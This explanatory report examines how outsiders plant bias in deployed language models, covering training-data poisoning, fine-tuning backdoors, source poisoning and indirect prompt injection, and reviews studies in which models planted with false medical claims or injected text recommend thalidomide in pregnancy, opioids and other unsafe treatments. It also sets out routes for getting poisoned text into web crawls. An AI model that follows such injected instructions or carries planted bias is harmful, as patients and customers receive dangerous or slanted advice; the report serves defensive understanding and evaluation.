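# Planted bias in language models: how outsiders steer a deployed model's answers, and why enterprises are exposed

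## Where a deployed language model gets its text, and how outsiders reach it

Planted bias is a slant in a language model's answers that someone put there on purpose. A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hospitals, banks and other organisations now build assistants on these models to answer staff, customers and patients. The provider is the company that builds or sells the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. Some of the text behind an answer comes from neither of them, but from the open web, suppliers, or strangers who send a document or a payment. Anyone who supplies this text may try to bias what the assistant tells the next user.

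Suppose a patient asks a hospital's AI assistant whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a blood pressure drug. Six sources of text affect the reply, and they differ in who can change them and how long a change lasts.

### The text behind one answer

The largest source is the training data, which gave the model its general knowledge before the hospital bought it. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens. Providers gather text on that scale by scraping the web, so anyone who can publish a page can try to get text into the training data. An outsider cannot be sure that a given page will be included, but if it is, its influence can last as long as the model stays in service. The UK government points out in *AI Insights*, guidance updated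 in March 2026, that models have long release cycles and do not get the overnight patches that ordinary software gets.

Fine-tuning data is a smaller, chosen set of examples on which the provider or the deployer trains the model further. A hospital might use notes from its own patient records. Fewer people can write to this set. They are the clinicians who write the notes, contractors who rate sample answers, and sellers of ready-made datasets. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to produce biased answers when a particular phrase appeared in the question. Security researchers call this a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue. Many hospitals start from an open model that they download, and the person who uploaded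 it may have altered its parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues also cite work by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main training methods that developers use to make models safe.

The hospital's developers write the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places before every conversation. They might use it to tell the model to keep to the hospital's own leaflets and to send dosage questions to a pharmacist. The prompt stays the same until a developer changes it. Outsiders normally can't edit it, but they can supply other text that competes with it.

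Retrieval is the easiest way for outsiders to get text to the model. When a question arrives, software looks up documents and gives them to the model to answer from. In NIST's example, a user asks a financial assistant for a company's net income in one quarter, the system fetches the published results, and the model reads the figure from them. For the patient's question, the system might fetch drug leaflets, a clinical guideline, the patient's own record and perhaps some web pages. Anyone who can add a file to those collections can influence the answer, including people outside the hospital, since records contain notes from other institutions. A bank's assistant that looks up recent transactions is exposed in the same way, because the payer fills in the payment reference. A planted document can affect new lookups until someone deletes it or the search stops finding it.

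Some assistants also have a memory, a set of notes that they save for use in later conversations. The assistant writes these notes itself, based on what it reads, so an outsider can add one indirectly by putting text in a web page or email that leads the assistant to save a note. The note stays until the user or deployer removes it, possibly long after the page is gone.

The last source is the patient's own message, which affects the model's answers for the length of the conversation. An outsider can sometimes alter this message before it reaches the model. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated malicious code in a web browser that did this while the person typing saw nothing unusual.

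### One stream, no reliable mark

Training and fine-tuning data shape the model's parameters. Everything else reaches the model as text, joined together, at the time of the question. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant", and a template turns the list into a single sequence of tokens. The markers that show where each role begins are also tokens in that sequence.

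Providers try to make models respect the markers by training them to rank their sources. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order, from highest to lowest authority, as the system prompt, the user, the conversation history, and tool results. The paper also identifies a difficulty that no ranking removes, which is that the same message can be data in one context and an instruction in another. An email can be plain information under one request and, under another, an instruction to share project details that the operator has forbidden anyone to share. A discharge note that tells the patient to stop a drug is both a fact about the patient's care and an order, so a filter that removed every order from the hospital's documents would also remove much of their medical content.

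Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it runs the text as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data in advance. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this remedy does not carry over to language models, because they only predict the next token and have no internal category of "data" or "instruction". He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

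Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured how much the markers affect which instruction a model follows. They gave 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) conflicting instructions, such as different ways of capitalising a field name, and varied only the position, role and label while keeping the wording fixed. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the first won in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. In every one of Alibaba's Qwen models, an operator's policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. It did better in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included the ranking. Yet in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled user text. Fewer than 3% of the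 replies that followed one line over another showed any sign of a conflict, so a user would rarely learn that there had been one. The results show that the system role protects an operator's policy less than its name suggests. However, the tests covered file paths and formatting on models of modest size, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to drug advice from a commercial system.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the weakness to the model's internal representations, which depend more on how a text sounds than on the marker around it. It is less clear than David C suggests that this weakness is permanent. *ASIDE* (2025) describes earlier tests in which no model reliably separated instructions from data, and proposes a change of architecture that encodes the two differently from the start. Models with that change separate them better,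 but still fall well short of what a parameterised query guarantees.

### What "poisoning" covers

Press reports often use "poisoning" for every way of tampering with a model's answers, even though some are harder to undo than others. A hospital can delete a bad document in a minute, but it can't remove a bad model that quickly. Goh and colleagues warn that, as a result of this loose usage, staff may mistake a defect planted before deployment for an attack on the running system and look for it in the wrong place. NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker must control: the training data, the model itself, the resources the model reads at run time, or only the ability to send it questions.

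| Term | What the outsider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds or alters training data, so that the trained model behaves as the outsider wants | A supplement seller fills health forums with false safety claims, and a provider later trains on them |
| Source poisoning | Plants documents where a retrieval system will find them, without touching the training | Someone slips a false leaflet into the folder that the hospital's assistant searches |
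| Direct prompt injection | Types text, as the user, that the model follows in place of the operator's instructions | From Goh and colleagues: a user tells the assistant to drop its rules and list the patients with a certain diagnosis |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts an instruction inside material that the model reads on someone else's behalf | From David C: a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve it |
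| Adversarial input | Makes small changes of wording or characters that alter the result | From Goh and colleagues: a user swaps letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, and a safeguard misses the question |

Source poisoning and indirect prompt injection are easy to confuse because both can arrive in a document. A model that repeats the false leaflet's claim is answering from its source as intended, whereas a model that obeys the order in the CV is treating data as instructions. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore stop the attack in the CV but not the one in the leaflet. In a banking example from the NCSC, which is also indirect prompt injection, an attacker sends a customer a payment request with an instruction for the bank's assistant hidden in the reference field. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of publishing content so that AI answers will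 repeat it, is closer to source poisoning, but the content need not be false, and the point at which honest marketing becomes source poisoning is debatable.

The browser attack that Lee and colleagues simulated doesn't fit the table well. NIST calls an attack "direct" only when the attacker is the user, but here the user was the victim, and their message contained a third party's text.

### Planted and accidental bias

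A model can be biased without anyone having planted the bias. It may have learned a stereotype or an outdated treatment from ordinary data, or it may react to details of a question that should not matter. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests for this with clinical case descriptions that vary the patient's gender, the tone or the format, and compares the treatment choices of models with those of clinicians. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which changes of tone, syntax and demographic detail shifted treatment recommendations by 7 to 9% on average.

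Planted and accidental bias can look identical if you have only the model's answers. NIST cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Showing that a bias was planted therefore requires other evidence, such as a document's edit history, a log of what the system retrieved, or a saved note with its date.

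### What an outsider can change in an answer

The simplest effect is a false statement, such as the assistant telling the patient that the supplement has no interactions when it does. A single false line in a trusted document may be enough to cause this. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a test of 20 models in which researchers inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes.

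An answer can also mislead while every sentence in it is true. If six trials examined the supplement and the reply describes only the four favourable ones, a fact-checker checking each line will find no error. Readers can notice the slant only if they know what the reply left out. NIST reports that researchers have used indirect prompt injection to hide information sources and to produce incorrect summaries.

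Another effect is a changed recommendation, in which the assistant steers the patient to a different product, drug or next step. The recommendation may rest on a false statement, a slanted selection of information, or neither, since "ask your pharmacist about brand X" asserts almost nothing. This effect is the most directly tied to money and physical harm. It is also the easiest to count, which may be why experiments so often use it to measure success.

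### Attack success rate

That measure is usually the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model gave the output the attacker wanted. The rate shows very little on its own. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a survival rate in a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, nobody can say the treatment is better without knowing the survival rate on the standard one.

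The equivalent in an attack experiment is a control condition, in which researchers ask the same model the same questions with nothing planted. If the assistant recommends the supplement in 60 of 100 attacked conversations and 55 of 100 untouched ones, the attack accounts for about five of the recommendations. In Lee and colleagues' controls, more than a quarter of the conversations about opioids repeated mildly inappropriate advice at the follow-up stage.

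In a study from outside security research, Yun and colleagues asked eight models about medical treatments, wording each question positively ("Is it safe?") and negatively ("Is it dangerous?") and supplying the same trial summaries each time. The paired answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the positive question twice in identical words, the two answers agreed only 76.2% of the time. The change in wording therefore accounted for roughly four of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, and the rest was the models' ordinary inconsistency.

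Repeated attempts can also inflate the rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that, for a published attack that allowed 392 attempts per goal, a 1% chance of success on each attempt gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. An experiment that counts "at least one success" therefore measures something different from one that counts single attempts, even if both report an attack success rate.

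The other is the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Where α is the true probability of success, the rate that researchers can expect to record is

recorded rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the recorded success rates are 60% and 46%. A control condition with the same judge catches some of these errors, because any "success" recorded there is either the judge's mistake or something the model does without an attacker's help.

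## False medical knowledge planted before deployment

A hospital that buys a language model rarely sees the data it was trained on. If someone has planted false medical claims in that data, the hospital can detect them only through the model's answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how little planted text it takes to make those answers more dangerous. Later accounts of the paper disagree on several of its numbers.

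### Poisoning The Pile

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* uses The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use for training. Its supplement sorts the collection's 22 parts by whether an outsider could get unchecked text into them if someone compiled the collection again today. It classes seven as vulnerable, including a large crawl of the open web, discussion sites and YouTube subtitles. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of research, supplies most of the medical content, but the web crawl also supplies a significant part. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the researchers count Wikipedia as stable because its editors police each other, but concede that they may miss vandalism of less popular articles.

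According to the technology site TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics. The researchers attacked some topics in each field and kept the others as controls. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write 5,000 false articles for each attacked topic, or 50,000 per field. The articles read like medical research but contradicted accepted practice, for example by playing down a treatment's side effects.

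In the first round the team trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters. Each poisoned model received false articles about one field, which made up either 0.5% or 1% of its training tokens. TechSpot describes these as shares of the text about the topic, but the supplement's token counts show that they are shares of all the training text. These are heavy doses, since 1% of the 31.4 billion training tokens is 314 million, about ten times the combined length of a field's 50,000 articles. Each article must therefore have appeared about ten times in the training text. The poisoned models produced more harmful text on the attacked topics and also, TechSpot reports, on unrelated medical subjects.

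The researchers then looked for the smallest share of false training text that still increased harmful content, this time using articles about vaccines. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, raised harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles cost US$5 to generate. Tangermann quotes these figures from the paper in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. Alber and colleagues name 0.001% as the smallest share at which they found a significant rise. The total of 100 billion tokens matches the larger of their two model sizes, 4 billion parameters.

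To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a sentence about a medical topic's symptoms, risks or treatment and let it continue. Reviewers then read hundreds of these passages, from the poisoned models and from a clean model used as a control, and judged whether each could harm a patient.

The quoted sentence leaves unclear whether harmful passages rose by 4.8 percentage points or by 4.8% of their former number. Percentage points is much more likely, because a few hundred passages could not reveal a relative change that small. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise this large about four times in a hundred, just under the usual threshold of five. He also names the use of a single training dataset as a significant limitation. TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect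 information at the lowest dose. As worded, that is a total rather than a rise, so it isn't comparable with the 4.8%.

Other accounts overstate the result. The team poisoned only small models that it had trained itself, but NYU Langone, the team's own hospital, describes an attack on GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Tangermann writes that at 0.001% "the entire thing falls apart", but the model produced about five more harmful passages in every hundred and otherwise worked much as before. That increase would be serious in a hospital, and it is hard to find because the model otherwise seems to work normally.

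### Why the standard tests missed it

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean one on the tests developers routinely use for medical models. These included 1,273 questions in the style of professional board exams, 4,183 from medical entrance exams and 500 about research abstracts. In these tests, the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

The board exam fails to detect the poisoning partly because a single topic makes up so little of it. If 25 of the 1,273 questions concern vaccines, and poisoning makes the model wrong on an extra 4.8% of them, its score drops by about one question, which nobody would notice. The multiple-choice format also hides the damage, because the planted claim may not be among the options, whereas a model writing freely can still produce it. Models this small probably score not far above guessing on these questions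 anyway, so poisoning can't lower their scores much.

Even a visible drop in a model's test score is poor evidence that someone planted false information, because further training of any kind can make a model forget things. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of a newer model, with 9 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities and another on true versions of the same statements. They then gave both copies 14,042 questions from a broad knowledge test. The falsely trained copy scored 4.39 points below the original model, but only 0.31 points below the truthfully trained copy, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When they repeated the comparison with a false fact about the spleen, the falsely trained copy lost 8.0 points, only 0.2 points more than the truthfully trained copy.

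An auditor might instead ask the model directly about the facts in question. Tian and Rizoiu compared such direct tests with a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cards using only the model's yes-or-no answers. After heavy training on false statements, eight models preferred the planted capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests, but the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with truthfully trained models. Direct questions can therefore exaggerate the effect on decisions. They can also miss it. In a smaller model with less false training, the program's choice changed from the right capital to the planted one in 63 games, and in 26 of those the model still preferred the right capital when tested directly.

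They saw something similar with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people over the fires and charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately. Facebook posts claimed that the police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Models trained on the posts included claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and briefings, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the requests did not mention arson. The models often repeated the story without the inflated number, so an auditor who searched their answers for "183" would have passed many of them. A hospital that tested its assistant for one known vaccine myth could make the same mistake.

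### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried three ordinary remedies on their poisoned models. They told a model to keep to evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts to read, and further trained a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. This evidence is limited because the models had not been trained to follow instructions, as commercial assistants are, and the test with abstracts used only nine of them.

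They had more success with a check on the finished answer. It relies on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "drug A, may treat, disease B". The graph they chose has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets, which its makers extracted by algorithm from PubMed. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the answer and rewrites its medical claims as triplets.
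2. A second, much smaller model matches each term to the nearest concept or relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" finds "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for the resulting triplet in the graph and treats a claim that it can't find as potentially harmful.

The graph records what a drug may treat but seldom what it does not treat, so early versions wrongly marked "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" as false. The team added a step that detects the "not" and reverses the verdict.

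The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, gives the second figure as 81.3%, but only 80.3% agrees with the combined score (F1) of 85.7% in the paper's abstract. NYU Langone says the screen works in near-real time and runs on consumer hardware.

These rates look less good when applied to a working hospital. The supplement also reports that the screen judged 78.1% of all passages correctly. Together, the three percentages imply that about 715 of every 1,000 passages were harmful and 285 were harmless. The screen caught 657 of the harmful passages but also flagged about 161 of the harmless ones, or 56%. If only 50 of a hospital assistant's 1,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch 46 of them at the same rates and raise about 535 false alarms, so fewer than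 one flag in twelve would be right. Better-written answers might cause fewer false alarms than the small models' output did. Even so, a hospital could not block every flagged answer, and its staff could not review them all, since they would make up more than half of all replies.

Many of the errors seem to come from turning prose into triplets, and from true claims that the graph doesn't contain. When the researchers tested triplets taken directly from the graph instead of prose, with shuffled triplets as the false claims, the combined score rose to 99.3%. The choice of graph also matters. A large US government vocabulary of medical terms recognised only about 11% of true, harmless relationships. For example, it had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

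Some errors would pass the screen even with a complete graph. A triplet that links a drug to a disease cannot record the dose or the patient's other medicines, so the screen would miss errors about either. It also could not detect an answer that misleads only by omission.

### A fraction or a fixed number

Alber and colleagues used the same reasoning as in their experiment to estimate the cost of attacking LLaMA 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 2 trillion tokens. TechSpot reports their estimate as 40,000 articles for under US$100. Both the number of articles and the amount of training text are 20 times those in the experiment. The estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

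Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They work at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean data. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

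The planted documents created a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its prompt contained a cue. The researchers gave each model the same 300 text openings with and without the cue and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable its tokens are. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. One hundred documents were not enough for any model size, but 250 produced increases of over 200 at every size by the end of training.

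The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives these fractions:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Planted tokens | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 420,000 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 420,000 | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 420,000 | 0.0003% |
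| 13 billion | 260 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of almost 22 from the top row to the bottom, but the attack worked about equally well on all four models. If the attack had required the same share in every model as in the smallest, the largest would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to poison in practice, because the web text they are trained on offers more places to plant a document and the number needed hardly changes.

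They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a cue was present. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and was nearly the same whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

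### From gibberish to bias

The 250-document attack made models produce gibberish, a crude effect that any user would notice, and only after the cue. Souly and colleagues did not plant a false belief or a product preference in any of the 72 models, so their result does not show that the same method can bias a model's answers. They also did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its account of the work, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds in larger models and for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code or bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

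Brand preference is closer to what a company might want to plant. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Pfizer over Moderna. They then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time without planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of training tokens, and 71.2% at 0.01%. Another tenfold increase in planted text added almost nothing.

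The results also fit an effect that depends on the amount of planted text better than one that depends on its share of the training data. The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.01% of the data for the smallest model (65 million parameters) is 260,000 tokens, and 0.001% for the 709-million-parameter model is about 284,000. Preference rose by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger, even though the fractions differ tenfold. This rough comparison of two models suggests that the finding about gibberish may extend to a subtler kind of planted behaviour.

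Most of the preference disappeared after Graf and colleagues gave each model a round of instruction tuning, in which it learns from sample conversations how to act as an assistant. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a rise of 19 points shrank to 2.6. Every commercial assistant has had far more of this training, so the result is reassuring for a hospital or bank. It also casts some doubt on how well the vaccine result would carry over to an assistant, because Alber and colleagues measured harm in raw models. Still, Graf and colleagues tested only small models and simple brand preferences, and Goh and colleagues' review cites backdoors that outlasted safety training.

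An attacker must also get the text into the training data; Alber's and Souly's teams put it there themselves. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text posted in public comment sections would get there, using saved copies of web pages to avoid spamming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Text aimed at a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which the team considers feasible with automated commenting. They tested only one public set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.

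Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. A filter that catches the attack in the 250-document study might therefore miss a commercial bias.

### Tampering after the main training

Someone who has a copy of the model can plant false facts by editing its parameters directly, without waiting for a web crawler. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing just 1.1% of its parameters. The false facts then appeared in the model's answers, including answers to related questions, while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up. A hospital's usual accuracy tests would probably not reveal an edit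 like this in a downloaded model, so the hospital would do better to check where the model came from.

Attackers can also plant false medical knowledge through fine-tuning data. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on medical examples with planted bad advice. In an earlier version, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, they found that as they raised the share of poisoned examples, the models suggested harmful drug combinations more often, recommended vaccination less often and ordered more unnecessary scans. GPT-4o's scores on medical benchmarks stayed about the same after the poisoned training, so benchmarks can miss poisoning in a widely used commercial model, as Alber and colleagues found with small research models.

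These changes resemble planted bias more than gibberish does. An unnecessary scan earns money for whoever sells scans, and a doctor who reads one such recommendation has no obvious reason to suspect it. Yang's team also used models that had already been tuned as assistants, so no more instruction tuning took place between training on the planted examples and use.

### Who has the advantage

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the planted documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. It also thinks publishing the 250-document result helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers already knew how to write poisoned text, and their main difficulty was getting it into a dataset. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always make that page longer.

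Acting after the attacker helps a defender only if the defender can recognise what the attacker left. Souly and colleagues themselves cite research in which a model learned planted responses to certain prompts that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for those responses would have found nothing. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned fine-tuning examples with little effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples, so checking each dataset separately may miss the danger.

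The argument also rests on the assumption that the defender is the provider. Graf and colleagues suggest several defenses a provider could use, such as filtering comments separately from the main text of a page, or comparing copies of the same page over time to see what strangers have added. A hospital or bank that buys a finished model can't do any of this. It can test the model and screen its answers, with the blind spots and false alarms described above, and ask how the provider filtered the data.

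For many deployers, indirect prompt injection may be a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026), a framework for the clinical use of language models, says this is often the case for tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf, though it acknowledges that poisoned models can pass common benchmarks.

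## Injected instructions in medical advice

Prompt injection works on a finished model, so the attacker needs no access to its training data. Lee and colleagues, who simulated the malicious browser code mentioned earlier, measured how often injected text makes commercial models give patients dangerous advice. Their study appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025.

### Twelve scenarios and 216 conversations

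The team wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for treatment and an attacker wants it to recommend something unsuitable. Five involve red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for conditions such as diabetes, cancer or rectal bleeding. Four involve oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a cough, a headache or dental pain. Two involve thalidomide or methotrexate for a pregnant woman, and both drugs can severely harm a fetus. The last involves meperidine, another opioid, for a patient whose antidepressant can interact with it fatally. Five board-certified clinicians on the team agreed on whether each scenario's harm level was moderate, high or extremely high. They considered how severe the consequences could be, whether the harm was reversible, and what regulators say about the drug.

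Each conversation had six turns: a complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the model's main recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. A program added the attacker's text to the patient's message at the third turn. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth.

For the seven scenarios with moderate or high harm, the injected text drew on what the patient had already said, so that the recommendation looked like ordinary medical reasoning. For the five most dangerous scenarios, it supplied false evidence, such as an invented guideline or research summary attributed to a reputable source.

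The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All three were small and cheap, the kind that health services with little money might choose. Each went through every scenario three times with the injected text and three times without it, for a total of 108 injected conversations and 108 controls.

| Scenarios | Unsafe at the main recommendation | Unsafe at the last turn |
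|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Meperidine with an antidepressant | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| All injected conversations | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

In the controls, the models gave unsafe advice at the fourth turn in 4 of 108 conversations. All six failed attacks were against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and oxycodone for a cough in three of six attempts. Haiku was also the most likely to drop the bad advice later. Its answers were still unsafe at the last turn in 14 of 36 conversations, compared with 30 for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Gemini. A patient who asked either of those two models whether the treatment was safe would usually have received the same bad advice.

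### Errors in the paper

The paper's success counts by harm level don't match its list of scenarios. It reports success in 33 of 36 conversations with extremely high harm and 42 of 45 with high harm. Since each scenario produced nine injected conversations, that implies four extremely harmful scenarios and five highly harmful ones, but the paper lists five and four. The authors may have swapped the labels. The three thalidomide refusals belong to the extremely high level and the three oxycodone refusals to the high level, so the list gives 42 of 45 for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 for high harm. Or the authors may have moved one scenario between levels during the analysis. Either way, the success rate for the most dangerous scenarios is 92 or 93%.

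The control figures don't match either. The total is four unsafe answers, but the breakdown by category shows only one, in an oxycodone scenario. The mismatch hardly matters at the fourth turn, where the gap between attacked and control conversations is very large. It matters more at the last turn, because the mildly inappropriate advice mentioned earlier appeared in 10 of the 36 oxycodone controls. The attack therefore accounts for about 8 of the 18 unsafe oxycodone answers at that turn, and the models' ordinary behaviour accounts for the rest.

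In the meperidine scenario, the paper reports that 5 of 9 answers at the last turn were unsafe, compared with none in the controls. It gives the P value as 0.06 in one place and 0.03 in another. If the attack had no effect, the chance that all five differing pairs would differ in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, so the larger value is correct and the result just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

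The study also can't show which strategy works better, because the team never tried both on the same scenario. Going by the list of scenarios, the context-based text succeeded in 60 of 63 conversations and the false evidence in 42 of 45. The 108 conversations consist of 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run three times, so they carry less information than 108 separate cases would. These limits don't undermine the main finding that when someone put well-written false instructions into a patient's message, these three models nearly always followed them.

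### The follow-up on stronger models

In October 2025 the team tried a refined attack on three of the most capable models then on sale: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used only the thalidomide scenario and ran it five times per model. This time the simulated browser code added the hidden text to the patient's first message, and the conversation lasted four turns. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude did so in four. No model recommended it in any of its five control runs.

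Claude took longer to give way to the attack. Its answers showed traces of the injected text only at the second or third turn, while the other two models referred to it immediately. In the run where the attack failed, Claude began to repeat the injected material and then corrected itself.

These 15 runs show that the attack can work against strong models, but they are too few to give a reliable success rate. A standard 95% confidence interval is 48% to 100% for five successes in five runs, and 28% to over 99% for four in five. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for the claim that flagship models "remained susceptible in 80–100% of cases", without mentioning this uncertainty or that the cases were 15 conversations about one drug. The runs also don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker than the older Haiku, which had refused thalidomide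 every time, because the two models faced different attacks.

All three companies have since released newer models. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat the test exactly on those models and update the 94.4% figure, because Lee and colleagues published only a redacted example of the injected text. They release the rest on request to editors and qualified reviewers, which is a reasonable precaution.

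### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control something between the patient and the model. Lee and colleagues suggest a compromised browser extension, a plug-in or an altered response from the software that connects to the model. But code that can rewrite a patient's message can often rewrite the model's answer too, in which case the model's robustness offers no protection. For an attacker in that position, injection is mainly more convenient, because the model writes a fluent answer that fits the patient's case and supports it in reply to questions the attacker didn't anticipate.

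The position of the injected text matters too. In this study it was part of the user's message, which models rank above documents and search results, so we can't assume the same success rate for a hospital assistant that reads the same words in a file. Still, a model arguably shouldn't recommend thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy no matter who seems to be asking, and the study is a fair test of that minimum standard.

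### Instructions hidden in medical images

Other researchers have tested a route that doesn't involve the patient's browser. Hospitals often receive scans from outside practices, on a disc or through a server, and someone could alter an image before it arrives. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took images of 18 confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each one, with and without an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. In some versions the instruction was in the typed request, and in others it was in the image itself or in the image before it. The 594 attacks raised the share of cancers that each model missed:

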